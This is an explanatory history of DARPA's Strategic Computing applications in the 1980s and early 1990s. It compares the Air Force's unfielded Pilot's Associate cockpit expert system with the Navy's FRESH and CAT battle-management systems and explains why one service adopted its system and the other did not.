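# The Pilot's Associate and Naval Battle Management in Roland and Shiman's "Strategic Computing"

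## What was the Pilot's Associate, and how far did it get?

The Pilot's Associate was planned as a set of five cooperating expert systems that would advise a combat pilot in flight. An expert system applies rules and facts taken from human specialists to a narrow class of problems. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, sponsored the project, and the Air Force supervised the work. The Pilot's Associate was one of the three original applications of Strategic Computing, DARPA's 1983–1993 machine intelligence program, whose history Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Enthusiasts compared the system to R2-D2, the robot that rides behind the pilot in *Star Wars*, though some in the military disliked the comparison.

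DARPA's 1983 plan for Strategic Computing described the Pilot's Associate only vaguely. Once the program was public, the agency paid several firms to explore the idea, including Perceptronics, a research company already working on its combat simulators. The firms settled on five expert systems: mission planning, system status, situation assessment, tactics and the interface with the pilot. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the chief engineer and the program manager at the Air Force's laboratory, group these in *Pilot's Associate* (1991) as two assessors, two planners and an interface. The situation assessor works out what is happening outside the aircraft, and the system status assessor does the same for the inside. The tactics planner responds to immediate threats, and the mission planner revises the prebriefed plan when events disrupt it.

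### From a stuck valve to a piece of advice

If a fuel valve stuck, one of the faults Lockheed later staged in a simulator, system status would detect it first and work out that the aircraft might be unable to use some of its fuel. That finding would then go in two directions.

Some findings go to the pilot's screens. *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA by Rouse and Hammer, two engineers who had worked on the interface, describes small pieces of code called message experts, rarely more than fifty lines long. Each handles one kind of finding, such as a compressor stall, and checks the state of the aircraft, the pilot and the surroundings before choosing a display, so in principle a valve warning need not push a missile warning off the screen.

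The other way leads to the planners. The mission planner would check whether the usable fuel still covers the route and, if not, propose another. Situation assessment would identify the threats along the new route, and the tactics planner would suggest a response if one came close. When the pilot accepts a plan, it becomes "active", and a second part of the interface displays what the plan requires. For a landing, that might be a map of the airfield and its radio frequencies.

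The weak point was that each expert system pursued its own objective. The Good Science Project, which has published a study of how DARPA ran these applications, reports that the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice as a result. For example, when fuel is short and a missile is approaching, a mission planner might recommend a direct, economical route while a tactics planner recommends a hard turn at full power. Choosing between them requires some idea of what the pilot is trying to do, but the designers did not want the system to ask. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) describes a system that would make its recommendations without stopping to quiz the pilot during air-to-air combat.

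Lockheed's team built a plan-and-goal graph to infer the intention instead. The graph is a network with the pilot's physical actions at the bottom and plans and goals above them. Rouse and Hammer use the landing gear as an example. A pilot who raises the gear might be climbing away, going around after a bad approach, cycling gear that failed to lock, or preparing to land on the aircraft's belly. A link joins the action to each of these plans, and each link has a rule with conditions. The belly landing makes sense only if no more than one of the three legs works, even after several tries. The program tests the conditions, moves up to a plan that fits, and continues upward until it reaches a plan or goal that is already active. Other links mark pairs of plans that exclude each other, or connect a plan to the information the pilot needs to carry it out.

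These rules have to describe what the pilot is doing, not what the pilot should do. For example, Rouse and Hammer argue that a rule for recognizing a low-thrust landing should be based on the thrust in use rather than on engine damage, because a pilot may practice such a landing with healthy engines. Some actions can't be interpreted correctly when they happen. Lowering the gear a second time is part of a normal landing if the gear locks and part of another round of cycling if it doesn't, which only becomes clear a few seconds later. Knowing the pilot's goals also resolves only some conflicts in advice, because the goals themselves can conflict, as when a pilot wants both to evade a missile and to keep enough fuel to get home.

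### Who built it

The Air Force Wright Aeronautical Laboratories, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning. During 1985 and 1986 its scientists wrote the system description and ran proof-of-concept studies with DARPA's backing. Their statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the contractor must do, contained no detailed requirements. One of the scientists later called it "an almost philosophical document" and thought the freedom was worth the obvious risk. This suited research because the teams could revise their objectives as they learned, but it left them without a written definition of what a finished Pilot's Associate had to do.

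The Air Force convened a board of AI researchers and a task force of experienced flight crews and engineers to guide the work. The teams were to improve early prototypes step by step. Lieutenant General Robert E. Kelly, the vice commander of Tactical Air Command, backed the project. For the first few years, DARPA left most of the direction to the Air Force.

In February 1986 the sponsors chose two teams. Lockheed-Georgia led a team of eight companies and universities and received $13.2 million for an air-to-air system. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three and received $8.8 million for an air-to-ground system. Each firm paid half of its costs, hoping for an advantage in the competition for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, the Air Force's next big fighter contract. If the awards covered only the government's half, the two projects together cost about $44 million.

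In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (2013), David S., Lockheed's technical lead, recalls how the larger team began. At a proposal meeting full of specialists in expert systems and user interfaces, somebody asked who would combine all these parts into one intelligent system. Nobody answered until David S. suggested that the prime contractor should do it.

DARPA also wanted the project to test Strategic Computing's speech, expert-system and parallel-processing technology and to give that research direction, according to *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987). Texas Instruments held a contract to integrate the results of five research groups.

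Speech recognition went comparatively well. By 1987 Texas Instruments had a recognizer for 200 words of connected speech, and the Air Force had it on F-16 fighters for operational testing by pilots. DARPA's 1983 plan had called for 500 words in noise, but the Good Science Project says the cockpit needed only about fifty simple commands. By that standard, the recognizer's vocabulary did not hold the Pilot's Associate back.

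### What the demonstrations showed

Two demonstrations from this period are easy to confuse. *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes a separate Boeing project, also sponsored by DARPA and the Wright laboratories. The project produced four prototype expert systems: a manager for the information shown in the cockpit, a situation assessor, a mission planner and a controller to integrate them. Boeing ran the systems on a stand-alone computer for symbolic processing and also with an engineering flight simulator.

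A test in March 1988 decided the reputations of the two main teams. McDonnell's team did poorly. Lockheed's system ran in a cockpit simulation. According to the Good Science Project, it identified and dealt with the stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan as the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. Lizza remembered the event as "the pinnacle of the program".

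Lockheed's system ran at one-sixth of the speed needed to keep up with an aircraft in real time, taking 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flying. DARPA's 1983 target was for expert systems to run at five times real time by 1993, which was 30 times faster than Lockheed's system ran.

The factor of 30 is a rough figure. DARPA set the target for expert-system technology in general, running on the parallel computers it expected to have by 1993, whereas the measurement covers one collection of programs five years earlier. Much of Lockheed's software was not running on the fastest machines then available. Both numbers are also averages over a long run, so they don't show whether the program was fast enough at critical moments, such as when it had to warn the pilot about a missile in time for the warning to be useful.

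In 1988 nobody was very worried about the delay. The planners expected to move the expert systems to parallel machines by about 1990. Even without parallel machines, if computers doubled in speed every two years, they would be six times faster in a little over five years, or by about 1993. That estimate assumes the programs would not grow, but the Air Force wanted them to do more.

A second successful demonstration followed in November 1989. By then Lockheed's team had rewritten programs in faster languages, moved some of the expert systems to newer machines, and added some ability to reason from imperfect sensor data.

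Rouse and Hammer describe the system in use in the most detail, and their account is less flattering. Running the Pilot's Associate live would have been several times slower than real time, so the simulator in their study played back a recording of the messages between the computers, timed to show what the system would look like at full speed. Because it was a recording, the pilot could not affect anything.

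The recorded mission had four advanced fighters escorting eight F-15E bombers to an enemy airbase. A retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 flight hours, who already knew the system intimately, watched the screens and objected whenever the choice of display seemed wrong. The 37-minute scenario revealed 22 problems. Only one came from a badly set number, which the engineers took as a good sign for the system. Most of the rest came from gaps in the knowledge base. For example, the system could not represent a pilot's need to know where certain friendly aircraft were, and it switched to a side view for every missile evasion, whether the missile came from the ground or from high altitude.

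As Rouse and Hammer say, the count comes from one pilot and one scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would go wrong. The kind of error is more informative, because a faster computer would still have shown the wrong display, only sooner.

### How it ended

Accounts differ on who changed the project's goal after its success in March 1988. The Good Science Project says the Air Force was pleased and chose to aim for a system that could help fly missions within three years. Roland and Shiman, drawing on an unpublished retrospective by Lizza, write that DARPA ordered the change, which shocked the people doing the work. Lizza was there, and the administrative record fits his version better, because the project moved from Strategic Computing to DARPA's prototypes office, which paid for it with advanced-development money.

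Under the new orders the team had to stop experimenting and deliver a low-risk, working product for an existing aircraft, using available computers. Roland and Shiman blame politics for the change. In 1986 the Packard Commission, a presidential panel, had recommended that DARPA do more to build prototypes for the services to field. In June 1988, three months after the demonstration, the House Appropriations Committee recommended deleting the project's funds, citing budget shortfalls and "uncertain transition potential", meaning doubt that the Air Force would take over the system. Clinton Kelly, who had run Strategic Computing, suspected an Air Force faction that preferred unmanned aircraft, though the book presents this only as his theory.

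Lockheed's engineers and the Air Force scientists were under pressure to produce results and worried about speed, so they chose a more conservative design. They replaced a loosely coupled "blackboard", a common store where separate programs post output for one another, with a tightly coupled design that used shared memory. McDonnell's contract ended in 1990, and Lockheed gave its final demonstration in June 1992.

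The final product was officially an "unqualified success". Lizza, who had supervised the program for the customer, called it a failure and thought the displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive". David S., who had led the work, recalled on a company website two decades later that the final demonstration was praised on technical grounds and by Air Force pilots. Neither account includes measurements. No such system had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

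In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman write only that the project delivered some useful components but "was canceled short of becoming R2D2". "Canceled" is misleading. Their earlier chapter and its notes describe a change of direction in 1988, the end of one contract in 1990 and a last demonstration in 1992, after which the Air Force fielded nothing. Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell support the later date in a paper in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), edited by Taylor and Reising, which puts the completion of the Pilot's Associate programs in 1991 and 1992.

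Their verdict also leaves out the technology that the engineers found missing. Banks and Lizza, writing a year before the program ended, conceded that it "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". It lacked adequate methods for reasoning under uncertainty, techniques for modeling the pilot, and development tools. They also described verification and validation, the work of showing that a program meets its specification and suits its real task, as a quickly growing problem. They thought these gaps were partly intended, since DARPA had wanted an application that would drive research. That is a fair reading of the program's stated goal, although Banks and Lizza were running the project.

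Other engineers' reports support most of the list. On uncertainty, the Good Science Project notes that the software could not recognize certain maneuvers and predict the resulting geometry. The missing displays in the 37-minute scenario are failures to model what a pilot needs. The evidence on verification is more mixed. Geddes (1991), in *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate*, describes a Lockheed team that had treated testing as part of design throughout the project. The two accounts can both be right, because a team may test from the first day and still be unable to show that its rules cover the situations the pilot will meet. Rouse and Hammer thought that no method could guarantee such coverage, and that engineers could at best certify that a program had gone through a sound process.

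Miller and Riley also cite the labor of collecting knowledge, which was perhaps the largest problem. The separate expert systems needed the same knowledge in different forms, several engineers had to keep those forms consistent, and new tactics or equipment could make any of it out of date. Honeywell later built a program that learned new plans from pilots' behavior in a simulator. It cut the time to add a tactical plan from about a week to about an hour, though Honeywell tried it on only one branch of tactics, mostly against surface-to-air missile sites.

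### What the Army's helicopter program inherited

The Army continued the idea in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program to fly a similar aid in an attack and scout helicopter. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, presents the program as an extension of the Air Force work. The Army's contractors kept the central method of inferring what the crew is trying to do and arranging the cockpit accordingly. They had to adapt it to two crew members who trade tasks, and to an aircraft that can stop and hover, which makes the order of events harder to predict.

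They also displayed the system's inferences on four small lighted buttons on each pilot's panel. The buttons showed its current estimate of the mission context and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the computer. If an estimate was wrong, the pilot could press its button to change it. Earlier systems of this kind did not give pilots such direct control.

In February and March 1998 eight pilots, in four crews, tested the aid in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. Each crew flew four long missions, two with the aid and two without it. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors and other equipment in all four, so the comparison isolates the aid's effect fairly well. On a standard questionnaire the pilots rated their workload at 46 points with the aid and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of their own performance did not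 change significantly.

The designers had set a pass mark of 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness, and three of the four display functions reached it. The estimate of the pilots' intentions did reasonably well on the only task the team had implemented it for, reacting to unexpected contact with the enemy. Pilots said it "frequently" recognized the situation but sometimes triggered when they meant to fly past the threat. The trial did not include the automatic division of tasks between the crew and the computer, because the team lacked the time and money.

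These are the opinions of eight people, reported by one of the system's developers before the team had finished analyzing the objective performance data. One result reflects the pilots' behavior more than their opinions. They could switch off any display function before or during the long missions, and all eight left them all on.

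## What did the Navy's battle-management programs deliver?

The Navy got working software from two programs, which DARPA grouped as Naval Battle Management. One served Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The other, the Combat Action Team (CAT), helped officers aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* assess threats. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) had listed a battle-management system for a carrier group among its first applications.

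The shore program was officially the Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program, or FCCBMP, pronounced "fik bump". It was to have five expert systems.

| System | Intended purpose | Start of work |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System) | Track ships' readiness and help to allocate them | 1984 |
| CASES (Capabilities Assessment Expert System) | Compare the strength of US and hostile forces | August 1987 |
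| CAMPSIM (Campaign Simulation Expert System) | Simulate the outcome of different courses of action | Due in 1988 |
| OPGEN (Operations Plan Generation Expert System) | Draw up operational plans to fit a given strategy | Due in 1988 |
| STRATUS (Strategy Generation and Evaluation Expert System) | Help to develop strategy for the whole theater | Due in 1988 |

CASES started nearly a year late, and Roland and Shiman say budget problems were probably the cause. The shore program was therefore mostly FRESH for the first few years.

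The most detailed outside account of FRESH is a Navy supply officer's master's thesis on adapting it for the Atlantic Fleet, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988). According to the thesis, Texas Instruments and BTG developed the system. A Texas Instruments engineer interviewed officers on the Pacific Fleet staff and turned what they knew into rules. FRESH cost about $10 million to develop.

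### The test bed at Pearl Harbor

Al Brandenstein, DARPA's program manager, wanted the Navy itself to run a working test bed, and the Navy set the requirements for the expert systems. The computers arrived in 1985 and went into a room near the operational headquarters. The test bed was running by March 1986.

The Navy fed the system the same data that came into headquarters but kept it isolated so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software under operational conditions and told the developers what was wrong or missing. The developers then improved the rules and displays, and Sherwood reports that new software arrived every 45 to 90 days.

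The arrangement had to serve two purposes that could conflict. *Out of the Laboratory*, by Weischedel, Walker and colleagues at BBN, explains that the software had to be sturdy enough to help with daily operations while researchers kept using it to try out new ideas. BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supplied the program's English-language interface.

The data were also less current than the plan suggests. According to Sherwood, the positions of American and foreign ships came in by computer as they were reported, but readiness ratings came every six hours. Information on each ship's weapons came on tape twice a week, because the designers of the data link had left it out. Staff typed in reports of broken equipment and ship movements.

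### What FRESH did

If a cruiser's air-search radar fails, the ship reports the failure along with a rating of how well it can still perform its main missions. FRESH issues an alert if the rating is below a threshold that the staff have set.

FRESH can then rank possible replacements by how well they could do the job, taking into account how long each ship has already been away. Navy policy limited deployments to six months, followed by twelve months operating from the home port. FRESH also estimates the fuel each ship would need to get there, explains its ranking, and lists the missions the replacement would have to give up. An officer can test several such changes without altering the real data.

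Sherwood thought FRESH was best at answering these "what if" questions. Its other functions were weaker. The daily alert summary listed ships that were marginally ready or not ready for combat but left out the reason, so the staff had to look it up. A low rating might mean a major equipment failure or just a lack of training in one area.

FRESH was supposed to produce five-year schedules from which the staff could derive quarterly ones. Instead, the staff spent weeks or months drawing up the quarterly schedules by hand, and FRESH extended them to five years. FRESH also planned each battle group around the maintenance of its main ship, usually a carrier. Destroyers need maintenance at other times, so their schedules had little credibility after the first year.

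The largest problem was the database, which contained duplicate and incorrect entries. For example, FRESH assumed that every ship in a class carried the same equipment as the first ship built. The Navy's parts center estimated that within five years of the start of construction, the later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. FRESH recommended replacement ships by their equipment, so it could recommend the wrong ship even when its reasoning was correct. When an answer was wrong, the developers had trouble telling whether the program or the data was at fault, which almost doubled the time they needed to fix it.

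### From fifteen hours to ninety minutes

The first FRESH prototype went into the test bed in June 1986, and its developers demonstrated it successfully to DARPA and the Navy two months later. Roland and Shiman write that by 1987 an improved version completed tasks in ninety minutes that usually took the fleet staff fifteen hours, and that the Navy was routinely using it to monitor the readiness of its Pacific ships.

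The tenfold saving is hard to check. Roland and Shiman do not identify the tasks or say who timed them, and it is unclear whether the fifteen hours are elapsed time or the combined labor of several people. No published evaluation supporting the figure has been found.

Sherwood offers some support. He watched FRESH handle equipment failures in minutes when the same work had taken several hours by hand, though he warned that he had not designed his study to prove its effectiveness. The Atlantic Fleet, which had no such program, told him that replacing a disabled ship could take several people a full working day or longer. Fifteen hours is therefore believable for the manual work, especially if it counts everyone's time. This evidence does not show whether FRESH chose better ships than the staff would have.

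The word "routinely" also needs qualification. In March 1988 Sherwood still described FRESH as a prototype and its real-time operational use as "very limited". It was mainly used to produce the alert summary for the daily staff meeting. Both accounts can be true, because a headquarters can consult a program every morning without relying on it to decide where ships go.

The Atlantic Fleet's staff were impressed enough to want a copy. Nearly all the inputs were standard Navy reports, so they would need no changes, but the staff wanted more detailed maps of the Mediterranean and the ability to include NATO allies' ships, country by country. Sherwood estimated that the changes would take at least nine months and 27 person-months of work, and warned that Congress might not pay for the transfer.

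In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman write that battle management "succeeded" and gave the Navy two expert systems that perform useful planning and analysis. They don't name them there. One must be FRESH. The other is probably CASES, since comparing the strength of two forces is a kind of analysis, though it could be CAT, which belonged to the same application. Weischedel's *Research and Development in Natural Language Understanding* reports that CASES was using an interface design from BBN in 1989, but evidence of how well CASES worked is missing. If the two systems are FRESH and CASES, the shore program delivered two of its planned five, and most of the evidence for its success concerns FRESH.

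### Asking questions in English

Officers at Pearl Harbor used the fleet database through two operators, on duty around the clock, as Weischedel, Scha and colleagues explain in *Research and Development in Natural Language Processing at BBN Laboratories*. BBN's program IRUS was meant to let the officers type their questions in ordinary English. It would pass each question to the database, to a program that drew maps, or to FRESH, so the officer would not need to know which of them could answer it.

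One of BBN's examples is "How many times was the Eisenhower C3 in the last 12 months?" C3 is the rating for a ship that is only marginally ready for combat. IRUS analyzes the question's grammar and turns its meaning into a logical formula. It works out what any pronouns refer to, then translates the formula into database commands. Here the commands have to search the carrier's past ratings and count the times it was rated C3.

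Much of the work on IRUS went into adding the Navy's vocabulary and the rules linking it to the database. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory in San Diego, did this with a team that included a linguist and people trained in computer science, but no AI specialists. In spring 1986 IRUS still covered a fairly small part of the database. By the August demonstration, Roland and Shiman write, it recognized 5,000 words, including proper names and naval terms. They credit its development to BBN, the Naval Ocean Systems Center and SAIC, a defense contractor.

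Some secondary accounts misdescribe IRUS. The Good Science Project lists it among speech-recognition systems, but it read typed sentences and could correct some spelling mistakes. DARPA treated speech as a separate project, for which the San Diego laboratory designed an unclassified imitation of the FRESH database. Roland and Shiman wrongly call IRUS a natural language "generator", whereas Weischedel describes it as the part that understood English. BBN and the University of Southern California joined it to a separate program that wrote answers in English, and demonstrated the combination in May 1987.

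It is unclear how much officers used IRUS. Weischedel and colleagues expected the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center to evaluate it in spring 1986, but no published result has been found. In 1988 Sherwood described FRESH as having a different interface, called Natural Language Menu.

### CAT aboard the *Carl Vinson*

CAT grew out of ZOG, a 1970s project at Carnegie Mellon University. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, and his colleagues there developed software to help run an aircraft carrier below decks. Keith Uncapher, a computing research manager, had long nagged Newell to apply AI to something practical, but Newell later told him that the ZOG system contained no AI.

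Roland and Shiman take the answer as typical of purists who stop calling something AI once it has a use. But the anecdote is secondhand and about ZOG, and it does not apply to CAT, which was a conventional expert system with a large set of rules.

CAT advised the officer who kept watch for the commander of a carrier group. Its main job, according to Haupt's *Knowledge Acquisition Tools and Knowledge Representation Strategies Development* (1988), was to estimate whether an enemy could locate the carrier well enough to target it. It considered factors such as whether a nearby enemy could coordinate with the Soviet ocean surveillance system and how far the American ships were restricting their radio and radar signals. Haupt worked for the San Diego laboratory, which developed CAT with Carnegie Mellon and the staff of a carrier group.

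Reports at sea often conflict. If one report suggested that a ship was American and another that it was Soviet, CAT could keep both possibilities and draw conclusions from each. Once there were grounds to reject one, CAT deleted it and the conclusions that depended on it.

CAT went aboard the *Carl Vinson* for testing in early 1986. Fleet exercises in May convinced the Navy that it was useful. An improved version followed in August, and the carrier took it on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. Roland and Shiman report that CAT showed "real promise" but could not run in real time, a serious limit for a program meant to warn of threats. They do not give its speed, and Haupt, who calls the deployment successful, gives no measurements either.

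Part of the difficulty was the number of separate facts that CAT stored. A rule-based program has to keep checking which facts satisfy the conditions of which rules, so thousands of small facts slow it down. At Carnegie Mellon, Haupt grouped all the facts about each ship together. In a test scenario, the new version ran in about 40 percent less time and held on average one-nineteenth as many items in memory. However, three of the 33 tactical rules that had fired in the original did not fire in the new version, including the ones that drew the highest-level conclusions, so it may have been faster partly because it did less work.

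### Building a knowledge base without seeing it

Much of the information CAT needed was classified, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. Twice a year they sent their latest version to the Navy laboratory in San Diego, which adjusted it and added to its knowledge base. The laboratory removed everything classified before returning it. The researchers had to guess what information the Navy would need and build the next version with false data. They could at least take the characteristics of ships and weapons from *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a published reference work.

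The result was two different versions of CAT. According to Haupt, most of the tactical rules at Carnegie Mellon differed from the Navy's, and secrecy was one of the main reasons. In July 1986, after CAT had been through the May exercises, the laboratory made a sanitized copy of the Navy's version so that the researchers could at least see how it was organized.

The effect is clearest in SKAT, the Smart Knowledge Acquisition Tool. Carnegie Mellon had planned for it to interview naval officers and write new rules from their answers. It could write all the tactical rules in the university's own version of CAT. Haupt then checked it against the sanitized Navy version, which had 2,347 rules. SKAT could produce the repetitive rules that explained CAT's conclusions, but none of the 879 that stored facts about ships and weapons.

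Haupt set aside several other groups of rules that clearly did not fit SKAT's template and examined about 205 of the remaining rules. SKAT could write only 38 of them without hand-written code. Of those, 32 were nearly identical, and someone would first have had to split them into simpler rules. Simple changes to SKAT would have raised the total to 69. These are estimates, because Haupt judged most of the rules by reading them and ran only a few through SKAT.

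Clearances alone would not have solved the problem, because the Navy's programmers had not written their rules with SKAT in mind. They often used features of the programming language to control when a rule could fire, and SKAT could not represent that kind of control.

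## Why did the Navy's system enter use when the cockpit system did not?

Roland and Shiman give three explanations for the fate of Strategic Computing's applications. The research rarely reached the teams that were supposed to use it. The military services backed some projects and ignored others. And the state of research determined which applications were possible, although DARPA had expected applications to drive research.

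These explanations cover the whole program, and they account less well for why the Navy used FRESH while the Air Force never fielded the Pilot's Associate. Support from users comes closest to explaining the difference, but advising a pilot in combat is also much harder than advising a headquarters.

### The general-purpose tools

DARPA's plan treated its research on chips, computers and AI as a "technology base" that the applications would draw on. For expert systems, the most important missing piece was a general-purpose shell. A shell is software that stores facts, applies rules and explains conclusions, and the customer adds the knowledge of ships or aircraft. DARPA hoped for cooperating expert systems that would have 30,000 rules, more than ten times as many as the Navy's version of CAT, and fire 12,000 rules a second.

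DARPA gave the job to two young companies with roots at Stanford University. Teknowledge designed ABE to join separately written programs and pass data among them, even if they were in different languages. IntelliCorp already sold a shell called KEE and promised to add many features to it, including the ability to compare several hypothetical situations and to withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it changed.

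Neither company produced the general tool. ABE was late and did less than Teknowledge had promised. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work, concluded that human developers would have to fit the parts of such systems together for the near future. IntelliCorp built a prototype with many of the promised features and put some of them into later versions of KEE. But its lead researcher left in October 1987, and the remaining staff worked on separate pieces that nobody combined.

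DARPA was also losing interest. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over its computing office in September 1987, thought expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow problems rather than through any general principle. He told both companies that DARPA's support would end with their current contracts.

The contractors for the applications therefore relied mostly on custom software. This helps to explain why the whole program fell short of its 1983 goals, but not why the Navy's system entered use and the Air Force's did not, since both services had the same imperfect tool in ABE. According to Hayes-Roth, ABE served as a prototype for CASES, the Navy's program for comparing forces, and engineers also used it to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate. Roland and Shiman report this but also say that Teknowledge could not create a version that would work on the program's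 applications. Perhaps ABE was good enough for trying out a design but not for running the finished product.

FRESH also suggests that Schwartz was at least partly right. Its developers wrote rules for one fleet staff's problems, and the staff got a useful system without a general-purpose shell.

The poor connection also had an organizational cause. The Good Science Project notes that the DARPA managers who ran the research did not answer to the managers of the applications. The Pilot's Associate team therefore could not require researchers to work on its problems.

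### The missing parallel computers

In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that forced automatic cuts in federal spending. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal 1986. After the cuts, and after Congress reserved $12 million for a computing center at Syracuse University, about $104 million was left. The budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million in January 1986 to less than $25 million in August. DARPA bought fewer of the experimental parallel machines, which work on many parts of a problem at once, and programmers had fewer chances to write software for them.

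Roland and Shiman write that some applications did not get the expected parallel machines as a result. Their two examples are Battle Management and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot truck that DARPA hoped would scout for the Army. But Battle Management is the application they call a success. If the Navy's program lost its parallel computers and still produced something the fleet used, the loss can't by itself be what held the other projects back. The truck is also a doubtful example, since they report elsewhere that a parallel computer called Warp arrived for it in the summer of 1987.

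The Good Science Project reports an early estimate that naval battle management would need about 10 billion operations a second, roughly ten to a hundred times the peak speed then available. FRESH mostly tracked the Navy's own ships, while the estimate was for a system that would also draw inferences about enemy forces and generate strike options. The Navy could postpone these harder functions and still have a useful program, but a cockpit adviser that ran too slowly was of little use for anything urgent.

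The Good Science Project judges that computer hardware improved about as quickly as DARPA's planners had predicted, but faster computers alone could not fill the gaps in the Pilot's Associate's knowledge base.

### How much the users' support explains

The strongest evidence for the importance of users comes from comparing four of the program's applications.

| Program | Support from the intended user | Where it was meant to work | Outcome |
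|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Command Center Battle Management | Pacific Fleet headquarters ran the test bed | Fleet headquarters | The Navy used FRESH, at first in a limited way |
| AirLand Battle Management | The Army shared the cost and tested prototypes | Corps and division headquarters | Due to pass from DARPA to the Army by 1990 |
| Pilot's Associate | The Air Force supervised the work | Fighter cockpit | Final demonstration in 1992, never fielded |
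| Autonomous Land Vehicle | The Army showed little interest | Roads and open country, with no driver | DARPA canceled it in April 1988 |

The Autonomous Land Vehicle had no willing customer. Its first phase cost more than $13 million, and in a November 1987 demonstration it averaged 14 kilometers an hour and steered around plastic trash cans in the road. But the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer, who misunderstood the experiment's purpose, complained that the truck would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

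However, the vehicle also had a serious technical problem, since no program could reliably interpret what its cameras saw. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA's Clinton Kelly asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, thought their answers too cautious, and raised the numbers by about twenty percent. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. An enthusiastic Army might have kept the project going longer, but it could not have supplied the missing algorithms.

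AirLand Battle Management looks more like the Navy's program. It was a set of expert systems for planning maneuvers and artillery fire, and its promoters hoped it would let a corps staff produce a battle plan in two hours instead of three days. The Army agreed in 1985 to pay part of the cost. It set up groups at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and elsewhere to collect the expert knowledge, and it tested prototypes as they became ready. One prototype, built by the MITRE Corporation for the 9th Infantry Division, received enthusiastic reviews. When Schwartz cut the other applications in his office, he appears to have spared this one, partly because the Army liked it so much and partly because it was about to leave DARPA.

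Roland and Shiman give no measurement showing that anyone achieved the promised two-hour plan. Besides the Army's enthusiasm, the project had the advantage of starting later than the original three applications, when its planners had a better idea of what expert systems could do.

The Pilot's Associate never entered service, even though the Air Force backed it from the start. The user's support clearly wasn't enough to get a system adopted, though it may have been necessary.

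The Good Science Project thinks the Navy's close working relationship with DARPA made the Navy's prototyping far more effective than the Air Force's. It also points out that FRESH was already installed at Pearl Harbor and running on real data when the Navy had to decide whether to use it, so the Navy had already gotten through much of the usual trouble of adopting new software.

Testing on live data was a real advantage, but the Navy had it partly because of the task. A headquarters can try out a program on live data in a nearby room. A fighter has no space for a separate trial, and in peacetime no enemy is firing missiles at it. However much the Air Force wanted its system to succeed, it had to rely on simulators and recordings.

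### Why a cockpit is harder

The most obvious difference was how fast each system had to work. FRESH helped with jobs that had taken the fleet staff hours, while the Pilot's Associate had to keep up with an air battle.

CAT, the Navy's shipboard system, had the Navy's support and the space of an aircraft carrier, but it still could not run in real time. This suggests that time pressure was a problem even where space was not. CAT is only one case, though, and secrecy had also made it harder to build.

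Space and weight were an obstacle in the 1980s, when Lockheed needed several computers to run its system on the ground. They became a bigger one after 1988, when DARPA told the team to use available computers in an existing aircraft. But the obstacle was temporary, because computers were shrinking quickly. By the mid-1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon were using a notebook computer to control a self-driving Honda Accord. Driving on a road is much simpler than air combat, so this doesn't show that a notebook could have run the Pilot's Associate.

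Navy staff had more time than a pilot to catch the system's mistakes. If FRESH recommended the wrong ship, a staff officer could check the recommendation before anyone sent the ship to sea. A pilot who gets bad advice about a missile may have no time to check it.

This also made verification, one of the gaps on Banks and Lizza's list, a bigger problem for the Air Force. The Navy had not solved that problem either, but it used FRESH as a prototype, with known faults, because its staff could catch mistakes. A pilot would have less time to check the cockpit program, so its engineers had to prove more about it beforehand.

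In another case, the Air Force adopted an expert planning aid when people could inspect the plan before takeoff. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a 1994 report by the US Department of Commerce, describes an AI program that the Army and Air Force used to plan how to load cargo into transport aircraft without upsetting their balance. The program reduced the work from about a week to about an hour, though the report does not explain how this was measured.

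There are too few cases to tell how much each cause contributed, since the headquarters programs had more time, space and opportunity to correct mistakes all at once. But the nature of the task explains why a project like the Pilot's Associate failed despite its users' support.

### Push, pull and the Gulf War

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, believed in "technology push", in which research advances on its own terms and reveals which applications are possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, preferred "demand pull", in which a chosen application sets the goals for research. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn was more realistic. Expert systems became good at planning, so planning applications followed. Computer vision improved less, so the robot truck could not meet its goals.

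The truck is good evidence for this view. Its builder, Martin Marietta, had to give regular public demonstrations, and its engineers avoided many of the newest ideas for fear of an embarrassing failure. Roland and Shiman argue that the application therefore stifled the research it was meant to encourage. The schedule was also a problem, because the applications began at the same time as the research they depended on. The Good Science Project says DARPA had little choice, since it had used the applications to sell the program to Congress.

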